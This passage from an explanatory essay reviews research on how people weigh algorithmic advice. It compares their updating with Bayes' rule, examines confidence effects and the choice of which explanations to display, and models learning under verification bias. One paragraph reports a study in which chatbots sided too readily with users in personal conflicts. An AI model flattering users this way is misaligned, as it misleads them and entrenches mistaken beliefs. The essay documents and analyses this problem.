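Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in Agarwal and colleagues' data on 227 radiologists. Across 15 kinds of finding, average accuracy was 90.1% without the algorithm and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more with the algorithm, a small difference but about as large as the average gain. This result is less secure than the one from the photographs. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a finer measure of calibration, and the analysis can't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make her benefit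 more.

### Weak reactions to close calls, strong reactions to contradictions

Kovach and colleagues examined single disagreements more closely in their photograph experiment. In each of 160 rounds, 377 people estimated the probability that someone was over 21, saw a recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. Half knew nothing about the algorithm, and the other half learned that it correctly classifies about 83% of people over 21 and about 70% of people under 21.

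Those rates are enough to calculate a benchmark. An "over" recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 divided by 0.30, or about 2.8, in favour of the person being over 21. An "under" recommendation has a ratio of about 4.1 in the other direction. The table compares people's average answers with what Bayes' rule gives if we take their first answers at face value and treat errors as independent. The figures in the two middle rows are approximate.

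| First answer: probability of over 21 | Recommendation | Average final answer | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| 45% | Over | 53% | 69% |
| 55% | Under | 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure changed their estimates much less than Bayes' rule implies they should have, and people who were nearly certain changed theirs much more. People who already agreed with the recommendation hardly changed their estimates. For example, when the first answer was 70%, an "over" recommendation should have raised the probability to about 87%, but on average it had no detectable effect.

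A simple rule would produce roughly these results. After an "over" recommendation, people behaved as if any answer above about 62% already agreed with it and needed no change. If their answer was lower, they moved it about halfway to 62%. After an "under" recommendation, the limit was about 31%, and people with higher answers moved about 30% of the way down to it. Kovach and colleagues found that rules of this kind predicted people's answers better than a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights like the one used for the radiologists. People who follow such a rule adjust their answer to fit the recommendation without considering how likely the algorithm was to make it.

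The large movements from near-certainty may be less of a mistake than they seem, because they may partly correct people's overconfidence. People often gave answers close to 0% or 100%, even though their first answers were on the right side of 50% for only 62% of the faces. Moving to 32% is a large overreaction if only 2.5% of the faces in the top row were really over 21, but it is the right response if about 14% were. If 20% were, Bayes' rule would give 41%, and the participants would have moved too little.

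This defence doesn't work for the middle rows, where people had hardly any confidence to correct. They still underreacted, unless the algorithm was also less accurate on the faces they found hard, which would make its recommendation weaker evidence than its average accuracy suggests.

Bayes' rule gives no single correct answer for the half of the participants who knew nothing about the algorithm. As Kovach and colleagues point out, the rule needs a likelihood, and someone who has no idea how a recommendation was produced could reasonably choose many different ones. This half nevertheless updated in much the same way as the other half. A strong disagreement should also make people trust the next recommendation a little less, as an earlier section explained, but the researchers found almost no sign of this after controlling for other differences.

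### Judging an algorithm by how often it agrees

People who never learn the right answers have to judge an algorithm's accuracy by other means. In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people with no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it had agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. Information about the model's overall performance changed this effect.

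This shortcut is sound under certain conditions. Let h again be the decision-maker's accuracy and a the algorithm's. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the share of cases on which the two parties agree is

agreement rate = (1 − h) + a(2h − 1)

If a person is right more than half the time, a more accurate algorithm agrees with her more often, so she can calculate the algorithm's accuracy, a, from how often they agree. Suppose her accuracy is 0.80 and they agree on 65% of cases. Then a = (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.75.

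If a person's confidence is calibrated, the questions she feels sure about are especially useful for judging an algorithm. After 20 questions on which her own accuracy is 80%, chance alone would typically put her estimate of the algorithm's accuracy off by about 18 percentage points. If her accuracy were 95%, the typical error would be about 11 points. The people in Lu and Yin's experiments were therefore relying on the more informative cases. But an algorithm that does well on easy questions may do badly on hard ones, where she most needs help.

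If she is overconfident, the shortcut makes her underestimate the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose she thinks her own accuracy is 0.95 when it is really 0.80. The same agreement rate of 65% then leads her to estimate the algorithm's accuracy at 0.67 instead of 0.75, because she attributes many of her own errors to the algorithm.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that she and the algorithm are both wrong on the same 10% of cases, rather than the 5% expected if their errors were independent. They now agree on 75% of cases, and she infers that the algorithm's accuracy is 0.92, although it is still 0.75. An independent algorithm with an accuracy of 0.90 would agree with her on only 74% of cases. Choosing between the two, she would pick the less accurate one because it shares more of her mistakes.

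Experiments with advisers support this concern. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that when people's errors are correlated with their advisers', the trust they form differs predictably depending on whether they receive feedback.

Kovach and colleagues' participants estimated the algorithm's accuracy after the 160 photographs. Those who had received no information put it at 67% on average, compared with the true 76%. Overconfidence could explain the gap. If they were as overconfident as the people Caplin and colleagues tested, and judged the algorithm purely by how often it agreed with them, they would have put it at about 64%. But those who had read that the figure was about 76% still put it at only 68% on average, so they evidently didn't all believe what they had read, or perhaps didn't all remember it. They underrated the "under" recommendations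 most, putting their accuracy at 62% when 80% were correct.

### When people doubt themselves

Disagreeing with an algorithm can also make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld that *Decision Support Systems* published in August 2026. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence and saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had set this estimate above or below the participant's own. Participants' confidence fell after they saw the AI's estimate, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice.

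The participants who kept their answers lost the most confidence, but Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are two possible answers and the algorithm is right 75% of the time. Someone who is 90% sure of her answer should keep it when the algorithm disagrees, but her confidence should fall to 75%. Someone who is only 60% sure should switch, and should then be 67% sure of the new answer, which makes her more confident than before. The fall in confidence therefore doesn't prove that the participants blamed themselves too much. To show that, the researchers would have had to establish how accurate participants had reason to think the AI was.

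Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy used the advice sensibly, in that 48% of those with low confidence moved towards it, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Every participant received advice, so confidence might have fallen anyway when people thought about the same question twice.

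An older laboratory experiment did include people who received no advice. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* had 458 people classify images and found that advice from an AI could increase overconfidence. Showing people how certain the AI was reduced this effect. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the older one compares people with and without advice, and advice that agrees with someone should make them more confident.

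People can also adopt an algorithm's level of confidence as their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that this happened less when they immediately learned whether each decision was correct. Some movement is reasonable, since an algorithm's low confidence may be a sign that the case is hard. But moving is a mistake if the algorithm's confidence is unrelated to how likely the person is to be right.

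Access to an AI can stop people from admitting that they don't know the answer to a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, people hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet almost twice as confident. This happened whether they had asked for the advice or just seen it on the screen. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and declined more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI.

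Using only questions that the AI gets wrong shows the harm that bad advice does, but it makes it hard to tell whether following the advice was unreasonable. A person who knows that an AI is usually right, and doesn't know that these questions are exceptions, should often accept its answer. The effect of the incentives is better evidence of a mistake. Paying people doesn't change how likely the AI's answer is to be true, so at least some people must have been accepting advice that they could have questioned with a little more effort.

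Chatbots can also disagree with their users too rarely. A study in *Science*, reported by Stanford University (2026), found that chatbots sided too readily with users in personal conflicts. The users became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the agreeable chatbots. In an earlier preprint, Cheng (2025) warns that undeserved approval can make people wrongly feel they have earned it.

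Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong. A user who is 50% confident that she is right should raise her confidence to only 53% if the chatbot agrees with her, but lower it to 33% if it disagrees. Disagreement from a chatbot that nearly always agrees is much stronger evidence than its agreement, so a user who welcomes the agreement and dismisses the rare objection is giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

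### Which mistake is it?

A person's answers are often not enough to determine what, if anything, she has misjudged. Suppose she gives a scan a 30% chance of showing a fracture, and an algorithm that is right 75% of the time reports one. If her 30% is calibrated and the errors are independent, she should raise her estimate to 56%. She raises it to only 40%. She may think the algorithm's accuracy is 61%, or she may know it is 75% but give the evidence only 40% of its proper weight. She may also have made no mistake, if the algorithm relies on the same shadow she has already considered and so adds little new information.

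Her first answer could also be wrong. If 40% of the scans she gives a 30% chance of showing a fracture really do show one, she should have ended at 67%, and her error is larger than it first appeared.

Caplin and colleagues compared people's confidence with their accuracy on photographs they judged without the algorithm's help, so they can conclude that people misjudged their own accuracy. Kovach and colleagues knew the algorithm's true accuracy and asked participants to estimate it, which lets them conclude that people misjudged the algorithm. However, telling participants the algorithm's accuracy hardly changed their overall estimate of it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have updated properly if they had believed what they were told.

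Agarwal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the radiologists gave the algorithm low weight because they failed to follow Bayes' rule or because they followed it with a mistaken idea of how the algorithm worked. A radiologist with a mistaken idea of the algorithm needs better information about it, including how far its evidence overlaps with hers. One who knows all this but combines the probabilities badly might do better if software combined them for her.

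Participants in these experiments reported probabilities but were never asked why they thought the algorithm had disagreed. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% may suspect that she overlooked something or that she misjudged what matters, and her answer doesn't show which. The finding that less able people gain more from an algorithm doesn't confirm the attribution effect either, since a low score can come from poor attention or poor comprehension. A direct test would measure attention and comprehension separately, ask each person after a disagreement how likely she thinks it is that she missed something, and compare her answers with how often she had.

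## Choosing whether to show the reasons

Whoever builds or buys an algorithm has to decide what to show with its recommendation: a score, the evidence it found, a full account of its reasons, or nothing. A display can succeed by making people accept the recommendation more often or by making their decisions more accurate. It may do one without the other, and many experiments measure only one.

### When more acceptance makes people more accurate

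With two possible answers, a recommendation can change whether someone is right only when she and the algorithm disagree. The decision-maker from earlier is right 75% of the time and her algorithm 85%. Over 400 scans, the algorithm alone is right on 85 and she alone is right on 45. Let r be how often she follows the algorithm when it alone is right, and w how often she follows it when it alone is wrong. The number of correct answers she gains is then

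85r − 45w

The next table compares three imaginary displays.

| Display | r | w | Disagreements in which she follows the algorithm | Correct answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| More persuasive | 70% | 70% | 70% | 28 |
| More informative | 60% | 20% | 46% | 42 |

She gains the most from the informative display, even though she follows the algorithm less often with it than with the plain one. The persuasive display doesn't help her tell good recommendations from bad ones, but she still gains from it because the algorithm is more accurate than she is. If they were equally accurate, she would gain nothing, and if she were more accurate, she would lose. The results of an experiment on displays therefore apply only to settings where the algorithm is more accurate than its users by a similar margin.

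### Two algorithms at a fashion retailer

The best-known evidence for hiding the reasons is a field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. They studied allocators, employees of a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

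For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The allocators couldn't follow how the model worked. Both the formula's and the model's recommendations sometimes contradicted the allocators' first judgements.

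The allocators accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple formula, and did better with it. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, and limit the finding to cases where the allocators felt very uncertain. Brown says that where the models were equally good, overruling the simple formula led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

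To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with ten allocators, two managers and two developers. When the formula gave a surprising number, allocators made up a story about how its inputs had produced that number, then used the story to justify overruling the formula. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. With the machine-learning model, allocators had nothing to base a story on. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers attribute the model's higher acceptance to both factors together, so a company that only hid the formula might see a smaller effect.

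Li and colleagues cite the experiment as broadly consistent with their model, and the acceptance results do fit the averaging effect. An allocator who knows that a formula uses only three weeks of sales also knows that it can't have accounted for a holiday she forgot. The machine-learning model might have accounted for it, so she has more reason to defer to that model.

The performance results fit the Bayesian account less well. Someone who uses Bayes' rule and wants only to be right can't expect to do worse because she can see the reasons, but these allocators lost sales by overruling the formula. This suggests troubleshooting, or a wish to look competent, which a later section discusses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two models used different data and so gave the allocators different advice to judge.

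A better test would show the same algorithm's recommendations with and without its reasons, and record whether each recommendation relied on a fact the allocator had overlooked. If averaging were the only effect, allocators who saw the reasons would still accept recommendations based on overlooked facts. They would mostly reject those that weighed familiar facts differently, and would usually be right to. Troubleshooters would reject both kinds, because they could think of an argument against either, and would often be wrong. The researchers could also ask allocators to predict the algorithm's output for a new product. If the allocators most confident that they understood the algorithm predicted badly and overruled it most, that would be strong evidence of troubleshooting.

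### One algorithm, several displays

A laboratory experiment removed the difference in data by using the same algorithm throughout. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 609 people who ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves each day before knowing the demand. Most made their own estimate, received the algorithm's recommendation, and then chose between the two. The table gives the share of rounds in which they chose the algorithm's number.

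| What people saw with the recommendation | Steady demand | Variable demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why the algorithm was designed as it was | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculated the number, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |

The "why" explanation made almost no difference. People who saw the calculation steps used the algorithm less than people who saw no explanation. That difference could be due to chance for those who saw only the steps, but this is less likely for those who saw both explanations. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the steps caused "computational overconfidence", making people think they could work out a more profitable number themselves. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and following it every time would have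 raised profits by about 10% on average.

Seeing the steps could also have lowered acceptance through the averaging effect, because people would have learned that the algorithm used only past sales. But overconfidence and averaging can also work together. Li and colleagues point out that someone who overrates her own comprehension is even harder to persuade in a comprehension difference, which makes hiding the reasons more persuasive by comparison.

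The hiring example shows how this could make reasons harmful. Suppose the manager's comprehension skill is 0.75 but she believes it is 0.85, and she has found nothing in either part of an application. The algorithm recommends an interview and shows that its only finding was relevant experience. The applicant is 56% likely to be suitable, but she calculates 40% and decides against an interview. If the reasons were hidden, she would calculate 80%, whatever she believed about her skill, and offer the interview.

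Li and colleagues cite similar evidence on acceptance from medicine. Clement, Ren and Curley (2024) observed higher adherence to an algorithm's recommendations about anti-rejection drugs when the individual recommendations came without explanations. Higher adherence would benefit patients only if the additional recommendations that people followed were mostly better than the decisions they replaced.

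Earlier experiments found that reasons often had little effect on whether people accepted an algorithm's advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, and some also saw the weight the model gave each fact. In the first experiment, people who saw a simple model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow it more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were.

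People who saw the model's weights were also worse at catching its large mistakes. The model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people who saw the weights corrected these prices less than people who didn't. This seems to have been a failure of attention, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual. Li and colleagues' model treats attention skill as fixed, but in practice a crowded screen may make people miss things they would otherwise notice.

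*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback, which meant telling people after each prediction what had really happened. In two experiments with about 1,500 participants in total, people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an algorithm's. Feedback increased how far they moved towards the algorithm's prediction by about 0.3 standard deviations. Explanations, shown as bar charts of the factors behind the algorithm's predictions, increased it by only 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and the increase was clearly above zero in only one of four comparisons. Neither feedback nor explanations improved accuracy much.

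### Explanations and wrong advice

Several experiments from 2026 separate good advice from bad, as the formula above requires. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was priced above $15,000. Participants answered, saw an algorithm's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the algorithm's answer. The algorithm was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

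An algorithm that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question provides no information unless users can tell when it is wrong. These users mostly couldn't. On average, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in twelve and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the algorithm.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how clearly they understood the algorithm, how competent they thought it was and how far they held it responsible for the result. Those who had seen explanations said they understood it better. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how this sense of understanding was related to adopting wrong advice, and found links in both directions:

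| Link between a sense of understanding and adopting wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the algorithm's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the algorithm responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

People who felt they understood the algorithm better tended to adopt more of its answers, both right and wrong. They also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with adopting more of its mistakes. But among people with the same trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who felt they understood the algorithm better were less likely to adopt its mistakes.

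This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not trust or a sense of understanding, which they measured after the task. Some people may therefore have rated the algorithm as competent because they had already followed it several times. The randomized comparison between people with and without explanations is more reliable. The reported correlations imply that people with explanations adopted about 0.3 more wrong answers in twelve and about 0.1 more right answers. With 200 participants, differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

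*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. People relied on an AI's prediction more when it came with an explanation, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the terms used above, r and w both rose, and the gain from one roughly cancelled the loss from the other. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

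Showing people an AI's answer before its explanation separates the effects of the two. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. They became more confident along the way, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

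The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, people gained only about a third of what they could have gained by always copying it. They accepted its advice too rarely, and the explanations didn't solve this problem.

The most favourable of these results comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studied an AI that combines several kinds of input. Participants saw either one overall recommendation or a separate output for each kind of input, with or without an explanation in plain language. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the separate outputs. The result only just reached statistical significance.

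It's unclear whether the gain came with more acceptance of bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 32% or a rise to about 44%, so explanations could have made people noticeably worse at catching mistakes. Showing separate outputs did measurably reduce how often people overruled wrong advice, so a designer who expects a breakdown of the recommendation to expose its weak points should check that users find them.

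### Evidence or weights

Most of these experiments compare giving people an explanation with giving them none. A more precise test of the theory would compare explanations that show people evidence they may have missed with explanations that show how the algorithm weighed evidence they already had.

None of the experiments above makes that comparison. The apartment experiments come close to making it for weights, because all participants could see the same facts but only some could see how the model weighted them. Showing the weights didn't increase acceptance, which is what the theory would predict for people confident in their own judgement. But the researchers never gave participants a fact they lacked.

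*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study of 208 people. It varied whether they could see the underlying evidence and whether they saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a number for its uncertainty. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. Someone who doubts an AI has little reason to believe its explanations but can still judge a source for herself. However, the study didn't assign people to be trusting or sceptical, so it doesn't show that evidence would persuade a sceptic more than an explanation would.

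Like the experiments in the previous section, these include no question about why people think the algorithm disagreed with them. A rise in acceptance could therefore come from the averaging effect, trust in a fluent explanation or a wish to finish quickly.

### What a designer can display

The hiring model can provide a benchmark for how much each display would help a manager who used Bayes' rule correctly. With the same values as before, the algorithm gives an applicant a 100% probability of being suitable if it found positive features in both places, 80% if it found one only in the place it treats as decisive, 26% if it found one only in the other place, and 3% if it found none. The table gives the share of all applicants the manager would judge correctly.

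| What the algorithm displays | Comprehension skill 0.82 | Comprehension skill 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.2% | 86.6% |
| Yes or no | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Its probability | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| The evidence it found, without a recommendation | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Full reasons | 93.2% | 91.6% |

#### A score alone

Li and colleagues suggest that a radiology system could report an overall risk score instead of marking features the doctor has already inspected and dismissed. But in their model, a score gives the user more information than a yes or no. For the manager with a skill of 0.82 who has seen relevant experience but no certificate, an unexplained yes raises her estimate to 53.5%, so she accepts it. A score of 80% raises it only to 46%, because the score makes it much less likely that she missed a certificate, so she refuses. Replacing yes or no with a score would cut the number of times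 she changes a no to a yes from 842 to 397 per 10,000 applicants, and would make her slightly more accurate. Real scores take many more values, but a precise score can remove much of the averaging effect a designer may want.

Showing only a score or recommendation makes the most sense when the algorithm is clearly better than its users and they can't quickly check its reasons. It also avoids showing them reasons that didn't produce the recommendation. But users then have little chance of noticing an individual mistake, so they depend on good evidence of how accurate the algorithm is on cases like theirs.

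#### Flagged evidence

For the manager with a skill of 0.82, a list of what the algorithm found is as good as its full reasons, because she is better than the algorithm at judging which findings are decisive. For the manager with a skill of 0.70, the list alone is worse than a bare yes or no, because she most needs the algorithm's assessment of which findings matter. If the list came with a recommendation, she could usually infer that assessment and would judge 91.4% of applicants correctly.

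Flags therefore suit people with good judgement who have too much to read, such as a lawyer looking for one clause in a long contract. The flags have to be quick to check and rarely false. Li and colleagues also recommend flags over detailed rationales that compete with a professional's own, but flags shown with a recommendation will often reveal the algorithm's rationale anyway.

#### Full reasons

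Full reasons do at least as well as any other display in the table, but the table assumes that the manager uses them correctly, which real users can't always do. In the experiments, explanations could distract people from an obvious anomaly, make them more confident without making them more accurate, or persuade them to accept wrong answers. The case for full reasons is strongest where users can check them against something else, and where users know less than the algorithm about what matters. Full reasons are also the only display in the table that could show an expert that the algorithm has the right facts but is weighing them badly.

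If a designer provides full reasons, shorter ones are probably better. Looking back at their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights made larger errors than those in the other groups.

#### Reasons after a first judgement

When people judge a case before seeing anything from the algorithm, their judgement is independent of the algorithm's, and that independence makes a disagreement informative. Judging first may also help them notice unusual cases. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. Something else may have caused the improvement, because the comparison is between separate experiments.

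Matschak and colleagues also recommend recording a first judgement, reminding users that the final decision is theirs, and requiring them to justify any change of mind, but they didn't test these measures. Their participants had already given a first answer and still adopted wrong advice, as did many people in the other experiments. Recording a first judgement also takes extra time and doesn't improve a poor explanation.

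The designer can measure r and w by seeing what the person would have decided without the algorithm. A trial comparing two displays needs many cases in which the algorithm is wrong, which are rare when the algorithm is good. To reliably detect a difference as small as 40.0% versus 37.7%, a firm would need about 7,000 wrong recommendations for each display. If the algorithm is right 85% of the time, that means nearly 50,000 cases per display, so most firms could detect only much larger effects unless they deliberately added errors.

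## Learning from outcomes who was right

A decision-maker who eventually learns who was right in her disagreements with an algorithm can count how often the algorithm was. After enough results, that count is a better guide to the next disagreement than general accuracy figures or a guess about what caused it.

### Counting results

With two possible answers, exactly one party is right in every disagreement. The Beta-Binomial rule, which applies Bayes' rule to repeated successes and failures, treats her starting opinion as if it came from earlier disagreements. Let m be her starting probability that the algorithm is right when they disagree, and S the number of earlier disagreements that her opinion is worth. If the algorithm then turns out to be right c times and she turns out to be right f times, her new probability is

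(S × m + c) / (S + c + f)

The decision-maker, who is 75% accurate, expected her algorithm, which is 85% accurate, to be right in 65% of their disagreements. Suppose she gives that figure the weight of ten disagreements, and that in the next 20 the algorithm is right 9 times and she is right 11. Her new probability that the algorithm is right in the next one is (6.5 + 9) / 30, or 0.52. She should still lean very slightly towards the algorithm, even though she was right more often in those 20. If her starting opinion had the weight of only two disagreements, the probability would be 0.47 and she should favour herself. If it had the weight of 100, because it came from a large trial, the probability would be 0.62.

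Beliefs should therefore move quickly at first and slowly later. With S at 10, the first result moves her probability by three to six percentage points, but the twenty-first moves it by less than two.

When she and the algorithm agree, the outcome changes both their records equally. Suppose she also learns the outcomes of 80 agreements, and both were right in 74. Her overall accuracy is then 85% and the algorithm's is 83%, but only the 20 disagreements help her decide whom to follow when they next differ.

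The rule treats all disagreements alike. If the algorithm is usually right when it reports a fracture she missed, but usually wrong when it clears a scan that worries her, she should keep separate counts for the two situations.

### When outcomes are missing

A decision-maker often can't find out who was right in every case. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, but doctors don't biopsy patients they have cleared. A judge finds out whether a released defendant returns to court, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Verification bias arises when the decision-maker learns whether the algorithm was right only in cases where she took one action.

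De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model what a person learns under these conditions. The algorithm is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. With each patient, the following happens:

1. She forms her own view about whether to do a biopsy, and the algorithm makes a recommendation.
2. She combines the two into a probability that the patient needs a biopsy, giving the algorithm more weight if she thinks it is probably the better kind.
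3. She does the biopsy if this probability reaches her threshold. The stakes are too high for her to do one just to test the algorithm.
4. If she does the biopsy, she learns whether the algorithm was right and updates her belief about it. If she doesn't, her belief stays the same.

In an earlier example, her accuracy is 0.8, and the algorithm is either a good one with an accuracy of 0.9 or a poor one with an accuracy of 0.6. Each accuracy is the same for sick and healthy patients. One patient in ten has cancer, and she does a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. With that threshold, she should follow whichever of the two she currently considers more accurate. That is the algorithm if she is more than two-thirds sure that it is the good one, because its expected accuracy is then above 0.8.

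Each time a biopsy proves the algorithm right, the odds that it is the good one rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each time a biopsy proves it wrong, the odds fall by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4. Suppose she starts out 75% sure that the algorithm is good.

| Patient | Her view | Algorithm | What she does | Result | Probability that the algorithm is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Follows it | No cancer | 43% |
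| 2 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Overrules it | Unknown | 43% |
| 3 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Overrules it | No cancer | 53% |
| 4 | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Cancer | 63% |
| 5 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Overrules it | No cancer | 72% |
| 6 | Biopsy | No biopsy | Follows it | Unknown | 72% |
| 7 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Follows it | No cancer | 39% |

One false alarm is enough to make her stop following the algorithm. While she is overruling it, she learns from her own unnecessary biopsies that it was right to advise against them, so she follows it again until the next false alarm.

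### Endless hesitation and false confidence

This cycle can continue forever, even if the algorithm is the good one. While she follows it, 100 patients lead to about 18 biopsies, of which 9 find cancer and 9 don't. Each biopsy that finds cancer raises her trust by a factor of 1.5, but each one that doesn't lowers it by a factor of 4, so she loses trust overall. The algorithm also correctly clears 81 patients, but she gets no results for them. While she relies on her own judgement, she does about 26 biopsies per 100 patients. The algorithm is right for 90% of the patients she biopsies, so her trust recovers.

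De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she never settles on an answer if the share of patients who need the action is low enough, which with these numbers means below about 28%. If the share is higher, and her threshold for a biopsy rises to match, she eventually becomes certain that the algorithm is good.

The opposite mistake is possible when most patients need the action. Suppose a surgeon works at a specialist clinic where 80% of patients need an operation, and she operates only if she is at least 80% sure that a patient needs it. She is following the poor algorithm without knowing it. Out of 100 patients, it recommends 48 necessary operations and 8 unnecessary ones. It also wrongly advises against operating on 32 patients, but she never learns about those errors. Because she sees 48 successes and only 8 failures, she becomes more and more convinced that the algorithm is good. With these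 accuracies, this can happen when more than about 70% of patients need the action. It isn't certain, because a few early failures may lead her to rely on her own judgement, and she may then discover that the algorithm is poor.

Forbidding the doctor to overrule the algorithm would not help. In the biopsy example, if she always had to follow the good algorithm, she would eventually become certain that it was the poor one. If she instead always followed her own judgement, and only compared the algorithm's recommendations with her biopsy results, she would eventually identify either kind correctly. She would then be choosing which patients have a biopsy by her own judgement, so an algorithm whose errors are independent of hers would not affect which of its recommendations she could check.

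#### What initial mistrust does

A low starting opinion of the algorithm protects against false confidence. If the surgeon starts out 90% sure that the poor algorithm is good, the chance that she will never stop following it is more than half. If she starts out only 20% sure, the chance that she will ever start following it is at most one in eight. A low starting opinion doesn't end the hesitation over a good algorithm, though. The doctor in the biopsy example keeps changing her mind whatever her starting opinion.

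De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a stronger kind of mistrust, in which a person gives her own reading extra weight whatever she believes about the algorithm. They prove that a moderate amount of this mistrust affects when she overrules the algorithm but doesn't remove either failure. If she gave her own reading so much weight that she never followed the algorithm when they disagreed, then, like the doctor who only compares results, she would eventually learn that the algorithm was better than she was, but she still wouldn't follow it.

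#### How much the result depends on ignoring unverified cases

Both failures depend on step 4, in which she learns nothing from a recommendation she can't check. But such a recommendation is still some evidence, for the same reason that a single disagreement is. In the biopsy example, the good algorithm advises against a biopsy for 82% of patients and the poor one for only 58%. Before we consider her own view of the patient, each recommendation against a biopsy should therefore multiply the odds that the algorithm is good by about 1.4. These small increases would soon outweigh the false alarms. Likewise, the surgeon could notice that her algorithm advises against operating on 44% of patients, when a good one would do so for only 26%.

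A decision-maker who applied Bayes' rule to every recommendation would therefore avoid both failures if she knew these rates, as the model assumes. But a real doctor often won't know how many of her patients have the disease, or how often a good algorithm would recommend a biopsy. She is likely to remember the biopsies and forget the patients she sent home. The model therefore describes how a conscientious person might go wrong better than it describes what her evidence could show.

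### Wrong beliefs about what the algorithm learned from

Even someone who uses Bayes' rule perfectly can draw the wrong conclusion from a prediction if she is mistaken about the data behind it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions about an outcome that the user's decision can change, such as how long a patient will live. Its algorithm doesn't take the patient's treatment into account, and bases its prediction on how similar patients fared under whatever treatment they received.

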